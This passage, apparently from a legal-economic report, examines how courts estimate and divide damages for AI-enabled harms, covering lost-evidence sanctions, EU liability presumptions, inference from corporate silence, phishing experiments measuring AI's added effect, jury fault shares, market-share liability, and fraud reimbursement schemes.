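That reasoning suits some AI cases better than others. Thousands of people who saw the same fraudulent advertisement, or applied for jobs through the same software setting, could plausibly rely on a shared sample. A patient in *Lokken* would find it harder, because the need for nursing care varies much more than the time people take to put on the same gear. UnitedHealth could argue that other patients' files prove nothing about that patient.

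Courts use a similar two-step rule for disgorgement. In *SEC v. First City Financial* (1989), a federal appeals court required the SEC to give a reasonable approximation of the profit connected to the violation. The defendant then had to show that the figure was wrong, and bore the risk of any uncertainty its own conduct had created. The approximated profit must still have a real connection to the violation. The claimants in *Rodriguez v. Google* failed partly because their expert's formula didn't measure what Google had gained from the data.

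### Lost electronic evidence and Google's chats

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic evidence that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and nobody can restore or replace it. The consequences then depend on the reason for the loss:

- **The loss harmed the other side.** The judge can order whatever is necessary to repair the harm, and no more. For example, the judge might let both sides tell the jury about the loss.
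- **The party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.** The judge can presume that it was unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must do the same, or decide the case against the party.

Even gross carelessness is therefore not enough for an adverse inference. The duty to preserve records normally begins only when a lawsuit is foreseeable, so the rule doesn't help claimants when a company deleted logs on an ordinary schedule before anyone complained. The news publishers' pending sanctions motion against OpenAI shows how much claimants can put into this kind of dispute.

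Epic Games' lawsuit over Google's Play Store is the best-known example of intentional loss of evidence. Google's internal chat system deleted many one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them, and Google left that choice to employees even after the lawsuit began. In 2023, Judge James Donato found that the company had intended to keep the messages out of the litigation. He told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic that December.

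Epic wasn't asking for damages, so no one had to turn the inference into a sum, which would have been difficult. Jurors can infer that deleted messages would have shown executives knew a policy was unlawful, but they have no obvious way to infer from the deletions that the overcharge was 8% rather than 5%. In the government's separate case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the same practice but imposed no sanction, because a sanction would not have changed his decision on liability.

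An expert whose client wins an adverse inference should therefore propose a specific way for the court to use it. If a platform deliberately deleted its records of who saw an advertisement, the judge could adopt the upper end of the range calculated from the platform's billing records. The judge would then use the inference to choose among figures already supported by evidence.

### Presumptions in European law

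A presumption is a rule that treats a fact as proved until the other side disproves it. Since 2014, the EU's Antitrust Damages Directive has presumed that cartels cause harm, but it leaves the amount to the judge. Hungary and Latvia also presumed an amount, 10% of the price, and Romania presumed 20%. A fixed percentage avoids years of argument but will overcompensate the customers of weak cartels and undercompensate those of strong ones.

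The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends presumptions to software, including AI systems. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The defendant can also ask the court to order disclosure from the claimant.

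Article 10 sets out what follows if the defendant doesn't comply, and covers some other situations:

- **Refusal.** If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Broken safety rules or obvious malfunction.** The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows either of these.
- **Typical damage.** If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
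- **Excessive difficulty.** Sometimes proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the technology is so complex. The court then presumes a defect, a causal link or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If a family in an EU country sued over a death and the chatbot's provider withheld the conversations, the court would presume a defect. The family would still have to show that the defect caused the death, perhaps with the help of another presumption. No presumption covers the amount of damages, which is left to national law.

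The directive also leaves out many of the people who lose the most from missing logs. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. A fraud victim's lost savings don't qualify on their own, and neither does the salary a job applicant loses when software wrongly rejects them.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. If a country is late, victims there can't rely on the directive against a company, because directives don't directly impose duties on private parties. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and victims may have a claim against the state. The new rules apply only to products that companies put on the market after December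 9, 2026, so most of the harms described so far fall under the 1985 directive, which didn't clearly cover software.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have closed part of the gap. It covered fault-based claims, including those for financial loss. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume that a company that refused had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states and the Parliament failed to agree.

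American judges sometimes relax the rules of proof without a statute. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that victims can rarely prove they would have obeyed a warning nobody gave them, so some courts presume it. Courts are also more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. He expects this to matter in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, where the evidence about what would have happened otherwise may be very unclear. These rules help a claimant get to a jury, but like Article 10 they don't give a figure for the loss.

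### What a company's silence implies

Economists have studied what an outsider should conclude when someone could reveal information and doesn't. Suppose a firm caused between $0 and $100 million of harm, with every value equally likely. The firm can show the court its records or stay silent, but it can't forge them. It pays whatever the court believes the harm to be.

If every firm has records, a firm gains nothing by withholding them. Suppose the harm firms caused is spread evenly between zero and $100 million, and the court begins by assuming that silent firms caused the average, $50 million. Any firm that caused less would show its records to pay less. Only firms above $50 million would stay silent, and their average is $75 million. The court would then charge silent firms $75 million, so those between $50 million and $75 million would reveal their records too. The average would rise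 to $87.5 million, and so on until the court assumed that any silent firm had caused the maximum of $100 million. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

Real firms sometimes have no records, and a court may be unable to tell them from firms that are hiding something. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Let q be the probability that records exist, and t the harm, in millions, that the court infers from silence. Firms with records reveal them if the harm is below t. The silent group is then a mixture:

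- firms without records, a share 1 − q of all firms, whose average harm is 50;
- firms with records and harm above t, a share q × (1 − t/100), whose average harm is (100 + t)/2.

The court's inference is correct when t equals the average harm across this mixture. Writing x for t/100, that condition simplifies to qx² − 2x + 1 = 0, and its solution gives:

**harm implied by silence = 100 × (1 − √(1 − q)) ÷ q**

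| Chance that records exist | Harm implied by silence | Average overpayment by a firm that really has no records |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $58.6 million | $8.6 million |
| 90% | $76.0 million | $26.0 million |
| 99% | $90.9 million | $40.9 million |

We should therefore expect a silent firm to be only slightly worse than average when half of all firms have no records, but much worse when nearly all firms have them. A legal duty to keep records raises q, so it strengthens the inference from silence even for a firm that breaks the duty. Medicare Advantage insurers must keep their records for ten years, so if UnitedHealth couldn't produce its files on denials from 2021, a court would have good reason to be suspicious. No law requires companies to keep logs of most scam advertisements and chatbot conversations for that long, so a gap in those logs is more likely to be innocent.

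The model leaves out other reasons a company might withhold records. Even a company with low losses to report might refuse because the records would expose its users or help claimants in other cases. A court that knows this should infer less from a refusal than the formula suggests. The court also needs a value for q, which it could estimate from retention settings, the records similar companies keep, or whether the company has used the same data for its own purposes.

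### Liability that discourages record-keeping

Some records exist by chance or because the law requires them, but companies also choose what to record. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating the risks of their products. A company can use test results to show that it was careful, but the same results may help a claimant prove causation or show that the company knew about a danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Regulators in other industries require testing and reporting, but AI developers in the United States mostly face no such requirements.

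His closest example to logging is a developer deciding how to release a model. It can offer access through an API, which can record what each customer does, or publish the model's weights so that anyone can run it on their own computer. If a criminal uses the published weights in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model was used. Publishing may be riskier, and it also leaves less evidence.

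An inference from silence partly offsets this incentive. If claimants had to prove every dollar and courts drew no inference, a firm without logs would often pay nothing. In the model with q at 50%, a firm with records pays $41.4 million on average, because it can reveal them when the harm is small, while a firm without records always pays $58.6 million. Records are therefore worth about $17 million to a firm that does not yet know how much harm it has caused.

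But this works only if the claimant can bring a case without the records. A fraud victim who doesn't know which company made the voice clone can't request its records, so there is no refusal from which to draw an inference. The inference is also weak against a developer that published its model's weights and never had logs to withhold. Legislators can deal with this by requiring companies to log certain uses, and Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law needs regulation alongside it.

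### Innocent loss and deletion for privacy

The main objection to presumptions is that they punish companies that did nothing wrong. Under the assumptions of the table above, if half of 1,000 firms have no records, those 500 overpay by about $8.6 million each, or $4.3 billion in total, and the firms hiding large harms save the same amount. At q = 90%, only 100 firms have no records, but each overpays by $26 million, or $2.6 billion in total. Better record-keeping therefore means that fewer firms overpay, but each of them overpays by more.

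A rule like 37(e) protects those firms by requiring proof of intent, but when a company is merely careless, the loss falls on the claimants, who had even less control over the records. *Mt. Clemens* seems the fairer starting point where the law required the company to keep the missing records, because the company could have avoided the problem by complying. It also lets the company rebut the estimate with whatever evidence it has left.

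Deletion for privacy is a harder case. EU data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and many ChatGPT users delete conversations because they don't want them kept. If a court assumed that every deleted log would have hurt the company's case, companies would be pushed to keep everyone's conversations indefinitely.

Companies could avoid much of this conflict by keeping totals after they delete the personal details. A platform can erase the list of people who saw an advertisement and still keep the number of viewers, the dates, the countries and the advertiser's payments. Privacy would be a weak reason for deleting those totals too. But nobody can match totals to bank records, so the bounds on the loss can stay very wide. A court that accepts deletion for privacy has to accept those bounds as well, unless someone matched the platform's list to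 the banks' records before the platform erased it.

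## Dividing the loss and paying claimants

The FBI recorded $893 million in losses for 2025 from complaints mentioning AI. This is a rough total for AI-enabled loss, meaning everything people lost in frauds where criminals used AI. AI-caused loss is the part the criminals would not have obtained without AI. The fraudster owes the victim the full AI-enabled loss, but a company that supplied the AI will argue that it should pay only the AI-caused part.

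### The attributable share

Suppose 1,000 people receive a scam message written without AI, and 10 of them lose money. Another 1,000 similar people receive an AI-written version, and 15 lose money. Call R the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Here R is 1.5, and five of the 15 victims are extra. In general:

**attributable share = (R − 1) ÷ R**

If R is 1.5, the share is one third, or about $298 million of the $893 million. At 1.2 it is one sixth, or about $149 million, and at 3 it is two thirds, or about $595 million. If R is 1 or less, AI added nothing to the loss. The calculation assumes that criminals used AI in all these cases, that they would have approached as many people without it, and that the average victim would have lost the same amount.

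The assumption about the number of messages is the weakest, because AI makes scams cheaper to run as well as more convincing. If AI lets a gang send twice as many messages, each 1.5 times as likely to work, the gang's takings triple, and two thirds of those takings are attributable to AI.

Nobody can tell which five of the 15 victims AI added. Each has a one in three chance of being among them, but a civil claimant normally needs a chance above 50%, which would require R to exceed 2. In 1995 an American federal appeals court applied the same threshold to Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, requiring evidence that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects. AI could also have caused more than five of the losses. If four of the ten people who would have fallen for the human message found the AI one unconvincing, nine of the 15 are victims because of AI, although R is still 1.5. To avoid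 having to identify them, a court could award every victim a third of their loss. The company would then pay the right total, but most of the money would go to people the human message would have fooled anyway.

### Experiments that measure R

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent fake phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university during its security training. Their system searched the web for each person's address and had AI write a personal message, at a cost of about $0.03 per message. Of the people who got one, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with 4.1% for a generic email written by a person, 3.7% for a generic one written by AI, and 24.2% for 100 emails that a researcher personalised by hand.

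Dividing 10.0 by 4.1 gives an R of about 2.4, but the two groups differed. The personalised AI emails went only to people with public information online, while the generic ones appear to have gone mostly to people without it, who clicked less. Comparing people with similar amounts of public information gives an R of 3.8 for those with a little and 1.2 for those with a lot. Few people in these subgroups received the generic emails, so both ratios are rough.

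Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. Personalized emails written by AI had a 54% click rate, the same as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance scams, in which a criminal befriends the victim for weeks before suggesting an investment. For a week, 22 volunteers each texted two partners whom they believed to be human, although one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% of volunteers (about ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (four people) for the human. If the two results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for R, the ratio of the AI's rate to the human's, runs from about 0.9 to 6.8. The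 partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which could explain some of the gap.

| Experiment | AI compared with | R | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic email by a person | 1.2 to 3.8 | 16% to 74% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personal email by a person | 0.4 | None |
| Heiding and colleagues | Control group | 4.5 | 78% |
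| Heiding and colleagues | Personal email by human experts | 1.0 | None |
| Gressel and colleagues | Trained human chat partner | 2.5 | 60% |

AI's share of the loss depends mostly on what the criminals would have done without it. If a gang used to send the same email to everybody, comparing its AI-written messages with generic ones is right, and AI may account for most of its takings. A gang with skilled writers may take no more per message with AI and only save on wages. An expert therefore needs evidence about the gang, such as its messages from before it adopted AI.

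None of these experiments measured financial losses. R for clicks equals R for losses only if the people AI draws in go on to pay as often as everyone else who clicks. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations, who said that senior staff take over to extract the money. The researchers also warn that their 46% doesn't predict financial loss. Their volunteers came mainly from a university and, unlike real targets, had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Investment scams account for most of the $893 million, but no experiment in the table tested whether people would invest.

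Evidence from likelier victims doesn't fill the gap. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so its click rate can't give R. Evidence on voices comes mostly from asking people what they would do. Up to 36% of people who heard or read AI voice scams said they would or might help a supposed relative in distress, and the best synthetic voices were about as persuasive as human ones. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey about phishing emails, warns that saying you would click is not the same as clicking. Comparing AI voices with human callers is also of limited use for voice cloning, because few criminals could imitate a stranger's daughter without it.

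A range for R is therefore more defensible than a single value. If R is between 1.2 and 3.8, AI would have caused about $149 million to $660 million of the $893 million, before any correction for victims who didn't notice the AI or complaints that mentioned it wrongly.

### How a jury divided blame in *K.G.M.*

The attributable share is the part of the loss caused by AI. If several companies contributed to the harm, someone must also divide the liability among them, and in American trials the jury often does this.

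In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who said that compulsive use of their platforms as a child had worsened her depression and anxiety. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The jurors put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*). Including the recommended punitive damages, Meta's share is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million (Good Morning America, 2026).

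Her lawyers used Meta's records to show what the company knew. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million in social* (2026) describes an argument in one document that the company had to "bring them in as tweens" to win with teenagers. Another memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. These documents help prove fault and justify punitive damages, but they don't measure how much of her depression came from Instagram.

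YouTube also used its records, which showed that she had watched Shorts, its feed of short videos, for about a minute a day on average since the feed launched in 2020, when she was about 14. She had been using YouTube since she was six, so the figure leaves out most of her childhood. Reports disagree about whether she joined Instagram at nine or 11. Full account histories from both companies would have let the jurors compare her hours on each platform in each year, though hours are only a rough guide to harm.

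The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not calculate an attributable share. Meta pointed to abuse at home as another cause. The reported shares add up to 100%, so they assign nothing to her home life, or to TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. The 70% is therefore not Meta's share of the causes of her illness. Multiplying $3 million by the roughly 2,000 related lawsuits to get $6 billion would not be a sound way to estimate total harm either, because the other claimants used different apps for different lengths of time. The trial judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed appeals in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

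A court could obtain better evidence for later cases. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025) suggests that judges or settlements could require platforms to run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months. The experiments would give a value of R for a feature such as endless scrolling, though only for current users.

Fault shares also affect how much a victim can collect. In the Tesla trial over the 2019 Autopilot crash, the jury set compensation at $129 million and put a third of the blame on Tesla, so the company's share was about $43 million. Suppose a court put 80% of the blame for Mark's £27,000 loss on the fraudsters and 20% on a platform. If each paid only its own share, he would probably get £5,400, since call handlers in Tbilisi are unlikely to pay. Under joint liability, he could collect the whole £27,000 from the platform, which would then have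 to pursue the fraudsters. In California, claimants can collect economic losses in full from any liable defendant, but each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for suffering.

### When nobody knows whose product it was

A parent who pays a caller with a cloned voice may never learn which company's tool made the clone. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court faced a similar gap. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a hormone meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed tumours decades later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't identify which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market and made each liable in proportion to its sales, unless it proved that it couldn't have supplied those pills:

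**company's payment = loss × company's share of the market**

In 1988 the same court confirmed that each company pays only its own share. If a claimant with a $1 million loss sues makers with 40%, 25% and 10% of the market, she gets $750,000.

Market-share liability would give voice-cloning companies a reason to keep logs, because a company could avoid paying by showing that it generated no such clip that day. But the rule suits voice cloning less well than it suited DES, which was the same drug whoever made it. A cloning company with strict identity checks might have half the honest customers and hardly any of the criminals, and a rule based on sales would make it pay for its competitors' carelessness. New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for handguns in 2001 partly because the guns and their makers' marketing differed. Tools that anyone can download and run privately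 also have no reliable sales figures. It would be better to divide losses according to each tool's share of known fraudulent recordings, if detection software can tell the tools apart.

### Blame inside a chain of AI agents

Sometimes the parties are known, but the harm came from their software acting together. One company's AI agent might choose a supplier, another's approve the invoice and a third's send the money. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for dividing responsibility in such chains. Each agent signs every message and cites the messages it acted on, so nobody can alter the record undetected. The system then reruns the events without a given message to test whether the harm still happens.

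One method scores each agent's responsibility from 0 to 1. An agent scores 1 if changing its conduct alone would have prevented the harm. If two agents each did enough to cause the harm, both would have had to act differently to prevent it, and each scores 0.5. The scores need not add up to 1, so they don't determine how to divide the loss. In the invoice example, all three agents would score 1 if each could have stopped the payment alone. Splitting a $30,000 loss equally would then be reasonable, but a court would have to supply that rule.

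In tests on teams of language models solving maths problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, against 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. Part of that advantage arises because the researchers defined the correct answer using the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses. A simpler test on 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault is more informative. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while the language models named a culprit every time, even when "none" was an option.

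The advantage disappeared when the events couldn't be rerun. On 184 existing logs from an earlier benchmark, a cut-down version of Audita picked the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models reading the same logs. Even the best method was wrong in nearly half the cases, which makes it a poor basis for dividing the loss. A claimant's lawyer should ask the companies to preserve the messages and the model versions, settings and tools needed for a rerun. Commercial AI services often give different outputs for the same input, so an expert may have to rerun the events many times with and without one agent's action. If the payment goes wrong in 60% of the runs with it and 20% without it, R is 3 and the attributable share is two thirds.

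All these results come from simulations. The method also needs a definite event, so it wouldn't suit a harm that builds up over months of conversation with a chatbot. When the researchers changed the agents' duties but not the facts, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Businesses can settle those duties in their contracts, and Solicitors Journal's *Algorithmic liability and the new tobacco parallel* predicts that arbitrators will decide many of the resulting disputes. Victims are usually not parties to those contracts and should not have to wait for the companies to agree on a split.

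### Schemes that skip the lawsuit

Some governments have decided in advance who pays for certain frauds.

| Scheme | Who pays | Condition | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, since October 2024 | The victim's bank and the recipient's bank, half each | The victim sent a UK bank transfer and was not grossly negligent | Cards, cryptocurrency, transfers abroad, amounts over £85,000 |
| EU payment rules, agreed in November 2025 | The bank, which can recover the money from a platform | The platform knew about the fraudulent content and left it up | Victims whom the bank doesn't have to refund |
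| Singapore, since December 2024 | The bank, then the phone company, otherwise the victim | The first in that order to have broken a listed duty pays | Payments the victim authorised |
| Australia, law passed in 2025 | Banks, phone companies and platforms | The company broke its duty to prevent scams | No automatic refund |

The British scheme is the simplest to run because nobody has to estimate R, prove where the victim saw the advertisement or decide whether a deepfake mattered. The bank normally has five working days to refund the money and may deduct up to £100. In the first three months, banks returned 86% of the money lost in cases that the rule covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, put the figure for all such fraud in 2024 at 59%, and the rule was not yet in force for most of that year. Australia's financial regulator found that the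 four largest banks reimbursed 2% to 5% of customers' scam losses in 2021–22. These figures cover different kinds of fraud, but that can't explain a gap this wide.

The British rule has limits that matter for AI investment scams. The victim who lost £162,000 in the Tbilisi fraud could have recovered at most £85,000 on a single claim. A victim persuaded to open an account in their own name and use it to buy cryptocurrency may get nothing, because the bank transfer went to their own account. Platforms contribute nothing to reimbursement, so the scheme gives them no reason to remove fraudulent advertisements.

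The EU rules address that, but they make the record of when the platform learned of the fraud very important. If 900 customers paid a fraudster and 600 of them saw the advertisement after a bank had reported it, the bank has a claim for the refunds it gave those 600. The rules will apply only after a transition period.

Under Singapore's framework, one party bears the whole loss, so nobody has to divide it by percentage. If a bank failed to send the required alerts, it pays even if the phone company also failed. But the framework covers only phishing, where a criminal uses stolen login details. It excludes victims who were tricked into sending the money themselves, so Mark would not have qualified. Australia's law covers more kinds of scam and allows fines of up to A$50 million. But victims have to complain and show that a company failed to meet its obligations, so a complaints body may still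 have to divide the loss.

### Finding victims and sharing out a fund

A court award or settlement for a large group usually goes into a fund, and an administrator has to find the people who are owed money. Logs are a poor way to find them, because one person may have several accounts or share a device, and old email addresses stop working. The 98 million users and 174 million devices in *Rodriguez v. Google* suggest the difficulty of matching accounts and devices to people. Bank records are better for finding fraud victims, because banks have checked their customers' identities. A notice letter can also cause harm if it reveals, for example, that someone used a period-tracking app. Criminals pose as refund services and target people who have already lost money, so the safest method is to pay the account that the money came from.

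If the administrator doesn't have reliable records, people have to fill in claim forms, and most don't. A 2019 FTC study of American class actions found a median claim rate of 9%. Rates were about 10% for people who received a full notice pack by post and 3% for those notified by email. Authors and publishers claimed more than 90% of the works in the Anthropic settlement, but people have much more reason to fill in a form for about $3,000 a work than for $20.

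If valid claims exceed the fund, the usual solution is to pay everyone the same proportion of their loss, known as a pro rata share:

**payment = own loss × fund ÷ total of valid claims**

Suppose 50,000 victims lost $50 million and the fund holds $20 million. If they all claim, each gets 40 cents on the dollar. If people with 9% of the losses claim, valid claims total $4.5 million, those people are repaid in full, and $15.5 million is left over. The administrator could use it to search for more victims, give it to a related charity or return it to the company. Returning it is the worst choice, because the company would then pay less when fewer people claim, however carefully an expert estimated the total loss, and would benefit from confusing claim forms.

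### Inferring who belongs to the group

Sometimes the records identify every customer but omit the trait that determines who was harmed. In 2013 the US Justice Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused Ally, a large car lender, of letting dealers charge Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers higher interest. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to about 235,000 borrowers, an average of roughly $340 each. American law generally bars car lenders from recording race, so the agencies inferred it from surnames and addresses.

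The method combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood contains 0.03% of the country's Black residents but only 0.01% of its white residents. Someone with that surname in that neighbourhood is three times as likely to be Black as white, so the method estimates a 75% probability that they are Black.

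Among 1,000 such borrowers, about 750 would be Black, and adding up the probabilities gives that total. Deciding whom to pay is harder. None of them would be paid under a cut-off of 80%, while all 1,000 would be paid under a cut-off of 50%, including about 250 white borrowers. According to a 2015 report in The Wall Street Journal, people with probabilities of at least 95% were to receive a cheque automatically, and those between 50% and 95% first had to confirm their eligibility. A Black borrower with a common surname in a mostly white area could easily fall below 50% and never hear about the settlement.

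Later tests used mortgage applications, where lenders do record race. In a 2014 study that the car-finance industry paid for, Charles River Associates found that an 80% cut-off identified only 24% of Black applicants. Adding up the probabilities instead overstated the number of Black applicants by 41%. The industry had an obvious interest in that result, but it is plausible because the census describes everyone in a neighbourhood, and the people who get loans there may be a different mix. The bureau's own test found that name and address together worked better than either alone, but it didn't show that the combination was accurate enough to decide whom to pay.

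These errors also affect the estimated loss. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues showed in 2019, again with mortgage data, that assigning people to groups by a probability cut-off generally exaggerates the gap between groups, and that the size of the exaggeration depends heavily on the cut-off. Weighting each person by their probability of belonging to a group tended to understate the gap. An expert can calculate the gap both ways, and can ask a random sample of borrowers for their race to measure the proxy's error.

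The same problem arises with hiring software. Workday says the data produced in *Mobley* contains no ages, so an expert might have to infer them from graduation years on applicants' CVs. Someone who finished a degree at 45 would look two decades too young and be wrongly excluded from the over-40 group. For paying claimants, rather than estimating the total loss, it is simpler to ask applicants for their date of birth.
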